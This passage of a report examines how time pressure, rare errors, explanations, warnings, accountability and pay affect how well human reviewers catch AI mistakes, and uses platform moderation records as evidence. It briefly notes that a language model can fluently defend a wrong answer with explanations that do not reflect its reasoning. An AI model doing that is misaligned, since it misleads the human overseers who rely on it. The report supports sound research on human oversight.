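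On the pairs that the system got wrong, accuracy dropped between the first and final answers by 44% at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. The difference between speeds was not statistically significant, though it would fit with more deference under pressure. Each person saw only two system errors at each speed, so a significant result was unlikely. An earlier attempt by Hua and colleagues with easier faces showed the expected pattern, also without significant effects.

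Participants' final accuracy was at most about 80%, compared with 92% for the system alone. They would have scored better by copying every answer, but then they would have caught none of its errors. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and also did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and matched or beat it. Following the aid improves accuracy, but it is a problem for an organisation that employs the person specifically to catch the machine's errors.

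The most reassuring figure, at least on the strict measure, comes from emergency medicine. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians simulated cases of injured patients, based on real ones from a children's hospital. The clinicians heard a report lasting about 90 seconds and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the patient needed blood or brain surgery. In some cases an AI recommendation appeared when the report ended, and a quarter of these recommendations were wrong.

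In an experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, clinicians working under a time limit saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions. They had started with the correct answer in 31 of these and switched to the wrong one in only two, or about 6%. Agreement with the wrong advice was much higher, at 34 of the 71 final answers (48%), but in 26 of those 34 the clinician had already chosen the wrong answer before seeing the recommendation. The experiment had no group without a time limit, so the effect of time pressure is unknown. The results do show that experts who have already made up their minds can be hard to mislead, even in a hurry.

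### When the advice arrives

The evidence that people rely less on AI under time pressure is thinner than the evidence that they rely on it more. As an example of less reliance, Rosbach and colleagues cite a pair of luggage-screening experiments in which participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. When an automated warning came before the inspection, time pressure reduced accuracy with or without the aid. When the warning came afterwards, time pressure reduced accuracy only for people working without the aid. These accuracy results do not by themselves show that rushed screeners ignored the aid. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that people searching medical images looked at less of each image both when they were rushed and when they had an aid, which if anything suggests more reliance.

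Cao and colleagues, as summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, found clearer evidence that time pressure can reduce reliance on AI. Participants made a first judgment, saw the AI's advice and could then revise. Giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on the advice less, but giving them less time to study the problem beforehand had no consistent effect. Rastogi and colleagues showed participants the AI's prediction from the start and found that those given more time moved further away from wrong predictions.

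Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that anchoring may explain both results. People start from an initial answer and adjust it as they think. A deadline cuts that adjustment short, so they stay close to whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own.

Time pressure probably weakens people's first judgment if it comes before they answer, and protects that judgment from being changed if it comes afterwards. This may explain the apparent exception in the face-matching experiment, where participants answered first and still leaned more on the system when rushed. The time limit applied only to viewing the faces. A two-second glimpse left participants with a weaker first answer, which they could then reconsider for as long as they liked without seeing the photos again. On the pairs that the system got wrong, people switched to its verdict after 33% of the first answers they had called a guess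 and 7% of those they had called definite. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* similarly found that people were more influenced by automation on difficult tasks.

In a campaign's review queue, the staff member sees a finished reply before she has formed any view of what the candidate said, and she may never form one independently. This is the less favourable order. Of the results above, those of Swaroop's advice-first group probably match her situation most closely.

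### Whether agreeing is quicker

Accepting a suggestion is usually faster than working out an answer, so people under a deadline have a second reason to accept it. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of people labelling ambiguous videos, pre-filled labels cut the average session from 190 seconds to 146, though the time saved doesn't by itself show how carefully people checked the labels. In Swaroop's timed experiment, volunteers took 41 seconds per puzzle when they saw the advice first and 55 when they had to answer before seeing it.

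The clinicians, by contrast, received the recommendation last, so they had to wait to use it. In 134 of 408 decisions, about a third, they had answered and moved on to the next patient before it appeared. Time pressure can evidently make people skip late advice as well as accept early advice. But saving time does not fully explain why people accept advice, because the face-matching participants agreed with the system more often after a brief look even though agreeing saved them no time.

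### The cost of disagreeing

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of a small extra task, with no deadline. 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, though the researchers had prepared the figures themselves. All the workers could mark a figure as wrong, but some also had to type in the correct one.

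People who had to type rejected fewer figures, so they missed more real errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for other factors. Having to type seems to have made people less willing to object without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. Whether that matters depends on the organisation's priorities. If 98% of a campaign's drafts are sound, a reviewer who objects less will make fewer mistakes in total, but more misquotations will reach voters.

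The effort of checking also depends on the kind of error. Workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category in the table, because they only had to compare what was on the screen. They caught 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Extra time may not help much with these errors. In the raw data, workers who took longer were no more accurate, though they were more accurate in the model that also included age, attitudes and other characteristics. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no consistent difference.

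The same experiment bears on the old argument about whether people over-rely on machines to save effort or because they trust them too much. The effect of the typing chore is evidence that they do it to save effort. But workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did, and Beck and colleagues found that attitude was the strongest predictor of performance. However, they could not assign attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the workers had answered the attitude survey.

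*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolates the effect of belief about the source more cleanly, because checking took almost no effort. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers each saw a student's exercise with every answer already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise that deserved an 8, and others saw one that deserved a 2. A randomly chosen label attributed the proposed grade to either a colleague or an AI.

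When the proposed grade of 5 was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague ended up about 1.4 points from the fair grade, and the AI label added another 0.3 points, an increase of 22%. When 5 was too generous, the label made no detectable difference, and teachers were off by 1.8 or 1.9 points either way. People can therefore defer to a machine even when the contrary evidence is in front of them and easy to read. But the AI label accounts for a small part of the error, since teachers were also far from the fair grade when they thought a colleague had done the grading. Goulas and colleagues had no comparison group that graded without seeing a proposed grade, so they cannot say how much of that remaining gap came from the proposal itself. They also did not test time pressure.

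This complicates the earlier case for giving more weight to effort than to trust. Effort still seems to better explain what changes when people are rushed, because a deadline has no obvious effect on how much they trust the machine. But trust may explain more of the difference between reviewers. Among Swaroop's volunteers, those who over-relied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half as well, with or without timers.

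### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In the campaign example, 2% of drafts are faulty. Errors were more common in all of these experiments, and far more common in most.

| Experiment | Participants | Time limit | How often the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology staff | 10 seconds per image | Substantially off on about half of the images |
| Swaroop and colleagues (main experiment) | 316 online volunteers | 60 seconds per puzzle, not enforced | 40%, half of it second-best rather than wrong |
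| Hua and colleagues | 129 online volunteers | 2, 5 or 10 seconds to view the faces | 8% |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | 35 clinicians | 30 seconds after the spoken report | 25% |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | None | 4 of the 7 scored items |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | None | Always |

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

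Searchers who keep finding nothing seem to start giving up sooner and demanding stronger evidence before they report a target. In follow-up experiments in 2007, Wolfe's group traced the effect mainly to the demand for stronger evidence, rather than to a loss of the ability to tell targets from clutter.

A small model shows how strong that shift can be. Suppose each draft gives the staff member some degree of suspicion. On a numerical scale, sound drafts average 0 and faulty ones average 2, and both vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. If a share p of the drafts is faulty, she makes the fewest mistakes overall by flagging every draft above

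1 + ½ × ln((1 − p)/p)

When half of the drafts are faulty, this threshold is 1 and she misses 16% of the faulty ones. When only 2% are faulty, the threshold rises to 2.95 and she misses 83% of them, even though she can tell faulty drafts from good ones as well as before. The higher threshold is sensible if a needless objection does as much harm as a missed error. To keep it at 1, she would have to treat a missed error as 49 times as bad as a needless objection, but a manager who complains whenever she holds up a good draft teaches her that needless objections are worse.

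The best evidence from real work that people miss more targets when targets are rare comes from breast cancer screening. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a test session, where half the cases showed cancer and the stakes were lower, they missed 12%.

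Nobody in that study had AI advice, and reading text for a misquotation isn't the same as searching an image. If the effect carries over, the earlier estimate that an error rate of 0.14% would make up for one-minute reviews is too optimistic, because the reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of the errors as they became rarer. A better AI system would still let fewer errors through in total, unless her detection rate started high and then fell sharply.

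Time pressure and the rarity of targets may well worsen each other's effects, since both encourage people to stop looking early. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) reports an experiment in which 45 novices searched X-rays for guns and knives through a small, mouse-controlled window, which let the researchers record how much of each image people uncovered. People with five seconds per bag missed more weapons than people with ten, even with an automated aid, and they uncovered less of the bags that contained no weapon. Running out of time counted as answering "no threat", which could explain some of the misses. Half of the bags contained a weapon, so the experiment could not test how time pressure and rarity combine.

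Reviewers probably perform better in the laboratory than they would at work, because frequent errors keep them alert. Low stakes may have the opposite effect. An online volunteer who approves a wrong prescription for an alien loses at most a small bonus, while a press officer who approves a misquotation may have to explain it to the candidate. The sessions were also short. Participants took about 22 minutes on average in the face-matching study and a median of 37 in Swaroop's main experiment, which is too little time to show how people review late in a shift, or after months with a system that is almost always right.

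The countdowns are artificial too. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because each case has a time limit. Someone with sixty drafts and an hour can hurry through the dull ones and spend five minutes on a claim that bothers her. Swaroop's volunteers had some of that freedom because they could take longer than the recommended minute, but the pathologists had ten seconds per image and could not use time saved on an easy case for a hard one.

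## Experiments on making reviewers more careful

An organisation that won't slow its pipeline may still hope to make each minute of review more effective. Researchers have tried explaining the AI's advice, warning people that it makes mistakes, telling them they are responsible for the outcome, making them wait or give their own answer first, and paying them to check. Most of these measures changed what people did, but they helped people catch errors much less reliably. Few of the experiments set a deadline of seconds.

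### Explanations

An explanation should let a reviewer judge the AI's reasoning as well as its conclusion. If a moderation system recommends removing a post because it threatens a named person, the moderator can look for the threat and keep the post if there isn't one. Language models can now produce fluent explanations at almost no cost. But these explanations are not records of how the model reached its answer, and a model can defend a wrong answer just as fluently.

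In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations at MIT Solve, a programme for social entrepreneurs that receives more applications than its staff can easily screen. They asked 228 people, 72 of them experts connected with the programme, to decide which of 48 health projects should reach the next round. Each person worked under two of three conditions: alone, with pass-or-fail recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4, or with recommendations plus written rationales of around 200 words. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each project.

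People who worked alone reached the same verdict as GPT-4 in 54% of cases. Agreement was 73% among those who saw a bare recommendation and 75% among those who also saw a rationale, so on average the rationale added very little. But when GPT-4 recommended rejecting a project on a subjective criterion, such as whether it was good enough to be worth an outside judge's time, people followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts.

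People can agree with an AI more often without judging worse. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the same experiment, reports that people given AI recommendations, with or without rationales, made better decisions than people working alone, but that adding rationales brought no further improvement. It also reports signs that rationales led people to reject more unconventional projects with high potential. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of a 2026 version by the consultancy Okoone, people who saw rationales rejected more projects that a panel of four experts would have kept.

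A campaign's drafting system in effect recommends approving every draft it produces. When GPT-4 recommended passing a project, reviewers agreed 88% of the time, with or without a rationale. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that a written justification would make the campaign's staff member approve more bad drafts, and no reason to expect that it would help her catch them.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) knew the correct answers, so they could tell whether participants were right to agree with the AI. The 320 online participants predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, or whether a student passed a course. They saw predictions from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some groups also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

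People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but their accuracy did not change significantly. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations raised agreement less than neutral ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Participants who saw the extremely persuasive explanations also took much longer to answer. Explanations took up more time than was recorded, because timing started only after the full text had appeared on the screen, word by word.

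Explanations may have such mixed results because they discourage people from following wrong advice in one way and encourage it in another. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people a price classification task with AI advice, and showed some of them which features had led to each recommendation. The explanations directly reduced how often people abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice. But they also led people to see the AI as more competent and to hold it more responsible for the decision, and people with those beliefs adopted more wrong advice. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, so the evidence on the role of these beliefs is correlational.

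### Warnings

A warning should lower people's trust in a system to the level it deserves. It takes only a few seconds to read at the start of a session.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which volunteers sorted fictitious tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI label appeared above each of the 60 samples. It was wrong for all 10 samples of one type and right for the other 50. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong.

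| Experiment | Participants | AI, no warning | AI with warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the AI's error rate | 175 | 29% | 13% if told "20% wrong", 20% if told "80% correct" | Not tested |
| 2: a general warning | 198 | About 30% | 17% | Not tested |
| 3: the same general warning | 243 | 35% | 32% | 4% |

In the first experiment, only the group told about the 20% error rate did significantly better than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The uninformed participants afterwards estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate, but they had followed its mistakes most often. Campaign staff who know how often their drafting system errs may therefore still not check its drafts.

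The general warning nearly halved the errors in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third, while people still had the AI's help. Even with the warning, they made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people who had no AI. The warning seemed more useful after the researchers switched the AI off, but that doesn't help reviewers whose AI stays on. Once it was off, people who had used it without the warning misclassified 24% of these samples, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never had AI help.

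Participants in the third experiment took about 13 minutes to classify 85 samples, or less than ten seconds each. Nobody was rushing them, and the unassisted group's results show that the samples were easy, so lack of time cannot explain why the warning failed.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 93 participants, mostly students, had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard, and then did the same for a second job. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Some participants received a warning about errors and an instruction to check the information. In the first task, they opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 in the control group.

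The people who checked more tended to choose better applicants. But the warned group as a whole did not choose significantly better ones, even though its members rated their own decisions higher, at 4.3 out of 5 against 3.7. All the groups averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement. The result still suggests that managers shouldn't judge a warning by how confident reviewers feel afterwards.

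### Telling reviewers they are responsible

In theory, people examine a decision more carefully when they expect to answer for it. Kupfer and colleagues told a third group that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. These participants reported feeling more responsible than the control group, but they did not check significantly more or choose better applicants.

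Older evidence is more encouraging. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. The type of accountability may matter, since Kupfer's participants expected to explain their reasoning rather than have their choices scored. A campaign worker may have to answer for both misquotations and late replies, but her manager can see the late replies more easily.

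Reminding the staff member that she is responsible takes almost no time, but it doesn't give her more time to check. If she has one minute for a four-minute check, the reminder mainly establishes in advance that the campaign will blame her for mistakes.

### Answering first and waiting

Another approach is to stop the AI's answer from becoming the reviewer's starting point. The reviewer can record her own judgment before she sees the answer, or the software can delay showing it to her.

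The best test under time pressure of having people answer before they see the AI's advice is Swaroop's experiment with puzzles about sick aliens. Answering first cut the share of poor advice that people followed from 59% to 44%, but increased the time per puzzle from 41 seconds to 55. At those speeds, a reviewer could handle about 65 items an hour by answering first, compared with 88 if she saw the advice immediately.

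Answering before seeing the AI's advice takes longer, which can cancel the benefit. Suppose 88 items arrive in an hour and any that the reviewer doesn't reach go out unchecked. If she answers first, she reviews only three quarters of the items. She resists 56% of the poor advice on those, so she stops about 42% of all the poor advice. If she sees the advice immediately, she reviews everything and stops 41%. Answering first is clearly better only if the remaining items can wait or somebody else can review them.

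In *To Trust or to Think?*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several ways of making people think about an AI's advice, including having them answer first, wait for the advice or request it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Reviewers may not always dislike working this way. Kupfer and colleagues report that Langer and colleagues (2021) found recruiters were more satisfied with their decisions when they saw an automated ranking only after reading about the candidates.

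A forced ten-second pause before each of 60 drafts takes ten minutes out of a reviewer's hour, and she gains little from it unless she has something useful to do while she waits. Judging first could take a campaign less time than these figures suggest, because its forty replies all come from one interview. The staff member could listen to the passage once and write down what the candidate said before opening the queue. She would still have to compare each reply with her note, but she would not have to find and play the clip forty times.

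### Paying people to check

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that even a perfectly rational person will rely too much on AI if checking takes effort and nobody pays for it. In their model, a correct decision earns a reward γ and a wrong one costs a penalty β. Solving the problem herself costs the person effort λ, while accepting the AI's answer costs nothing. If she would be right with probability P_H and the AI with probability P_AI, she does at least as well by accepting its answer whenever

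P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a reviewer earns one point for a correct decision and loses one for a wrong decision, and the effort of working out the answer herself is equivalent to losing 0.2 points (λ). If she would be right 95% of the time (P_H), she has no reason to do the work when the AI is right at least 85% of the time. A bonus of λ/P_H, or about 0.21 points, for each correct answer she reaches independently would remove the incentive to rely on a less accurate AI. In a busy queue, λ also includes the value of the other items she could have handled in that time, so the bonus would have to grow with the queue.

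Holstein and colleagues tested three payment schemes on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images, or about ten seconds per image. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence for solving images on which the AI's confidence was low.

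| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer outright | Accuracy | Images finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 51% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Flat bonus | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Targeted bonus | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced outright acceptance, but part of that reduction came from participants who gamed the bonus by choosing to solve an image and then submitting the AI's answer anyway. Such matches occurred at a rate of 45% with the flat bonus and 17% without a bonus. Some of the matches must have been honest, because a person who works out the right answer will often agree with the AI, but participants also wrote that they had copied the AI's answer for the money.

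The effect on accuracy is doubtful. Holstein and colleagues report the differences as statistically significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would normally be well within chance with 60 people in each group. The most promising result is for images on which people generally do better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the targeted bonus. But people offered that bonus also finished fewer images. Multiplying accuracy by images finished gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person in five minutes, compared with 16.3 without a bonus.

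A targeted bonus also works only if the AI's confidence scores are reliable and the employer eventually learns which decisions were right. Holstein and colleagues consider content moderation a plausible setting because platforms log individual decisions. A campaign would have more trouble using such a bonus, since it might never discover most of the errors its reviewer missed.

### When the reviewer has only seconds

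Researchers need to test a remedy at two speeds to find out whether it still works under time pressure. Of these experiments, only Swaroop's clearly did so.

| Remedy | Experiment | Time available or used | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Lane and colleagues | 2.5 minutes per project | No improvement over a bare recommendation |
| Warning | Vicente and Matute | Under 10 seconds per sample, by choice | Fewer errors in two experiments, no clear change in the third |
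| Responsibility | Kupfer and colleagues | Up to 10 minutes for ten applicants | No significant change |
| Answering first | Swaroop and colleagues | About 55 seconds per puzzle with timers | Followed 44% of poor advice instead of 59% |
| Targeted bonus | Holstein and colleagues | About 10 seconds per image | Possible small gain in accuracy, fewer images finished |

In Swaroop's experiment, the advantage of answering first grew from 5 percentage points without timers to 15 with them. But even with timers, people had most of a minute. The advantage probably shrinks when they have much less time, because a first answer based on a two-second look, as in the face-matching experiment, is easier to give up.

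These experiments do not settle whether the other remedies would work when reviewers have only seconds per item. Prose explanations seem the least likely to work, because most people need more than half a minute to read a 200-word rationale. Warnings and reminders of responsibility add no time per item, but they can help only if the reviewer has time to act on them. The warned recruiters opened more pages, which a moderator with five seconds per post cannot do. The targeted bonus is the only remedy here that researchers tested with seconds per item. It seems to have shifted effort toward the images where people could add most, but it did not increase the total number of correct answers.

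### Explanations that speed up checking

Most of these remedies give the reviewer more to do in the same time, but some explanations could reduce the work. A rationale for rejecting a health project is arguably a poor test of explanations, because it gives the reader an argument to weigh and little that she can verify quickly. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations could reduce overreliance, depending on how hard the maze was and how much effort the explanation took to use. Beck's results point the same way, since workers caught far more of the errors they could find just by comparing numbers on the screen.

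In the campaign, a useful explanation would be a link to the exact second of the interview that a reply quotes. If this cut a proper check from four minutes to 45 seconds, which no warning or bonus could do, one reviewer could handle 60 drafts an hour and be busy only 75% of the time. The average draft would wait a little over two minutes, according to the queueing formula used earlier.

The 45 seconds are hypothetical, and the link would help only with errors that a reviewer can check against the recording. It would reveal a misquotation, but not that the campaign had sent an accurate reply to the wrong audience. It could also make a misleading reply look well supported, because the system that wrote the draft would also choose the clip. A genuine clip might end just before the candidate added a condition, so the reviewer would need to keep listening for a few seconds after the quoted words.

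## What platform records show about content moderation at speed

Social media platforms handle far more material than any experiment could, and some publish records of their moderation decisions. These records cover real posts and deadlines, but they usually show when a decision took effect, not how carefully anyone made it.

### One post, from upload to appeal

Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million users, records its moderation decisions in a public log. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the log for 2025 and reconstructs how the system works.

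Suppose a user uploads a photograph of an old scar. Bluesky's software sends it to Hive, a commercial classifier that returns 128 scores for things such as blood, nudity and self-harm. Fixed rules then turn 16 of those scores into labels. If the self-harm score is 0.96 or higher, the post gets a self-harm label and most users see a warning before the picture. Screening usually takes a few seconds and involves no human. Bluesky published these rules in 2024 and may have changed them since.

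If the post passes, a moderator will probably see it only if somebody reports it. The moderator can leave it alone, label it or remove it, and the author can appeal. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on how platforms handle content, requires platforms to give the author reasons and forbids them from deciding appeals by software alone. A European user's clearest right to a human reviewer therefore begins after the post has been removed.

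The strictest legal deadlines start when a government agency or a victim asks a platform to remove something. They mainly put pressure on any person who has to check the request, because automated screening is already fast.

### How much a moderator handles

New EU rules require platforms to report how many moderators they employ directly and how many work for contractors, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. A headcount doesn't measure how long each decision takes, and dividing all decisions by the number of moderators would be misleading because software makes many of the decisions.

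One of the few public estimates dates from 2020, when Paul Barrett of New York University reported that users and software flagged about three million items a day on Facebook, which had around 15,000 reviewers. If people reviewed all of them, each reviewer would have handled an average of 200 a day, or one every 2.4 minutes in an eight-hour shift without breaks.

If software clears the obvious posts, moderators are left with those that take longer to review. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, timed 1,854 survey participants as they chose which of two invented posts more clearly broke a hate speech policy. They took 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, probably because they had to look at the topic, the replies and other context. If half the posts in a queue take 31% longer than the rest, removing the easy half raises the average review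 time by 13%. In the capacity inequality, V falls but L rises, and a quota based on the old mix becomes too high.

Davidson also found that AI reasoning models wrote more before answering on the kinds of cases that took people longer, and suggests using the length of that reasoning to pick posts for human review. But for individual decisions the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19, so length would be a weak guide to any one post.

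### How much software decides

Platforms must send the EU a statement of reasons for their moderation decisions. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, about 245 a second. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

A few marketplaces dominate the data, so the 43% isn't a figure for social media, according to an independent site, also called *DSA Transparency Database*, that presents the records by platform. Google Shopping alone can delist hundreds of millions of products a month. People may not have judged every decision in the other 57%, because platforms can also describe a decision as partly automated.

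Singh and colleagues tried to infer human involvement from the outside by measuring the time between a post's creation and its label. They assumed that a label applied within seconds came from software and that one applied after hours or days probably involved a person. They also judged 1,000 labelled posts themselves to see whether they agreed that the posts were harmful.

| Label | Median delay after posting | Researchers agreed the post was harmful |
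|---|---|---|
| Porn | 5.5 seconds | 100% |
| Sexual | 6.2 seconds | 86% |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 92% |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 51% |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 89% |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days | 67% |

Bluesky's transparency report confirms that people apply the last three labels by hand, so the method seems to sort labels fairly well. But it can't measure how much attention a moderator gave a post, because the delay includes the time before anyone reports the post and the time the report spends in a queue. A moderator might have spent only ten seconds reviewing a post that was labeled after eight days.

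Two other labels show that the delay can be a misleading sign of human review. The label for sexual artwork had a median delay of 10.8 days, yet Bluesky reported applying none of these labels manually in 2025. An earlier Bluesky report says most followed appeals by artists whose work the software had misclassified. Removals had a median delay of 8.5 hours, which Singh and colleagues count as a sign of human oversight. But the removed posts, about 210,000 in all, included only 31,000 distinct ones, and half of all removals came between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after posting. This pattern suggests that somebody was removing spam in batches rather than judging each post separately.

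Nearly all of the rude posts were replies, and the researchers judged them without seeing the conversation, which the moderators may have seen. The low agreement on these posts therefore doesn't show that moderators are worse than software.

Bluesky missed harmful posts more often than it mislabelled posts. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers judged 27 harmful. Bluesky had labelled six of them, all by software. With so few posts, the true share of harmful posts that Bluesky labels could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 41%. Bluesky had labelled none of the 17 harmful posts in the categories people handle, most likely because nobody had reported them. Giving moderators more time per post wouldn't have prevented these omission errors.

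### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

During the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also take disputes to independent bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

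A platform can reverse 30% of appealed decisions and have a much lower error rate overall, because users appeal only some decisions. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly. Appeals come from 200 users whose posts were wrongly removed and 400 whose posts were rightly removed. The platform restores 160 of the wrongly removed posts and, by mistake, 20 of the others. It has reversed 180 of 600 appealed decisions, or 30%, but only 5% of its removals were wrong. If it had wrongly removed 2,000 posts and the same 600 people had appealed, the reversal rate would still be 30%, but the error rate would be 20%.

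So the reversal rate depends heavily on who appeals, and the platform influences that. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). The 52% comes from an even more selective group, people who kept going after the platform had made its decision. Appeals also don't reveal harmful posts that nobody noticed.

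The Bluesky data allow a rough comparison between reversals and errors. Bluesky withdrew about 207,000 labels on posts, between 1% and 2% of the labels it applied to posts in 2025. The researchers disagreed with 16% of the labels they checked, but they had sampled the categories equally. If each category is weighted by how often Bluesky uses it, they disagreed with about 5%, still more than twice the share that Bluesky withdrew.

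Corrections also came slowly. The median spam label appeared 1.7 seconds after the post, but when Bluesky withdrew one, it typically did so more than six weeks after the post. For self-harm labels the median was 21 hours.

### AI help with reporting illegal posts

Moderators depend on reports, so an error in one can send a post to the wrong queue or lead to an excessive penalty. The DSA requires users who report illegal content to explain why it is illegal, which most people aren't trained to do. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could help.

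The study's 450 participants in Germany went through a simulated feed of 12 posts. Two were illegal, for example because they incited hatred or offered drugs for sale, and participants had to choose which provision of German law applied. A third worked without AI, a third saw one suggested provision with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions. For everyone with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

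When the AI was wrong, 46% of those who saw a single suggestion chose the correct provision, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides. When it was right, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these results mean the arguments produce more correct reports overall if the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. The arguments also took longer to use when the AI was right, with a median of 236 seconds per report compared with 204 for the single suggestion.

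This result is better than those of most earlier experiments on explanations, perhaps because a list of competing arguments doesn't give the user one answer to accept. The list helped most when the AI's wrong suggestion was legally close to the right one, and less when the suggestion was irrelevant, since people caught many of those errors without it.

Choosing the right law did not make people more restrained. When the AI suggested a provision that was too broad, 92% of people who saw arguments on both sides asked for a severe measure such as removal, compared with 82% of the single-suggestion group, though this difference too could be chance. Neither kind of help improved the written reasons. The experiment also didn't require anyone to finish a report in seconds, and because Sekwenz and colleagues excluded some participants for reporting harmless posts, it can't show whether AI help leads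 people to report too much.

### The legal deadlines

The DSA itself requires platforms to handle reports in a timely way but sets no number of hours. Other laws do.

| Law | What it covers | Time limit | What starts the clock | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation | Terrorist content | 1 hour | An order from a national authority | Applies since June 2022 |
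| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones | 48 hours | A valid request from the person shown or their representative | Platforms' removal duty began in May 2026 |
| India's IT Rules | Content that an authority or court considers unlawful | 3 hours, previously 36 | An order or notice | Changed in February 2026, under challenge in court |

Requests arrive as unevenly as the campaign's drafts, so a short deadline requires spare capacity. Take one reviewer who can check 15 orders an hour, under the same assumptions as in the simplest queueing case earlier. The chance that an order takes longer than T hours is then

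e^(−(15 − a) × T)

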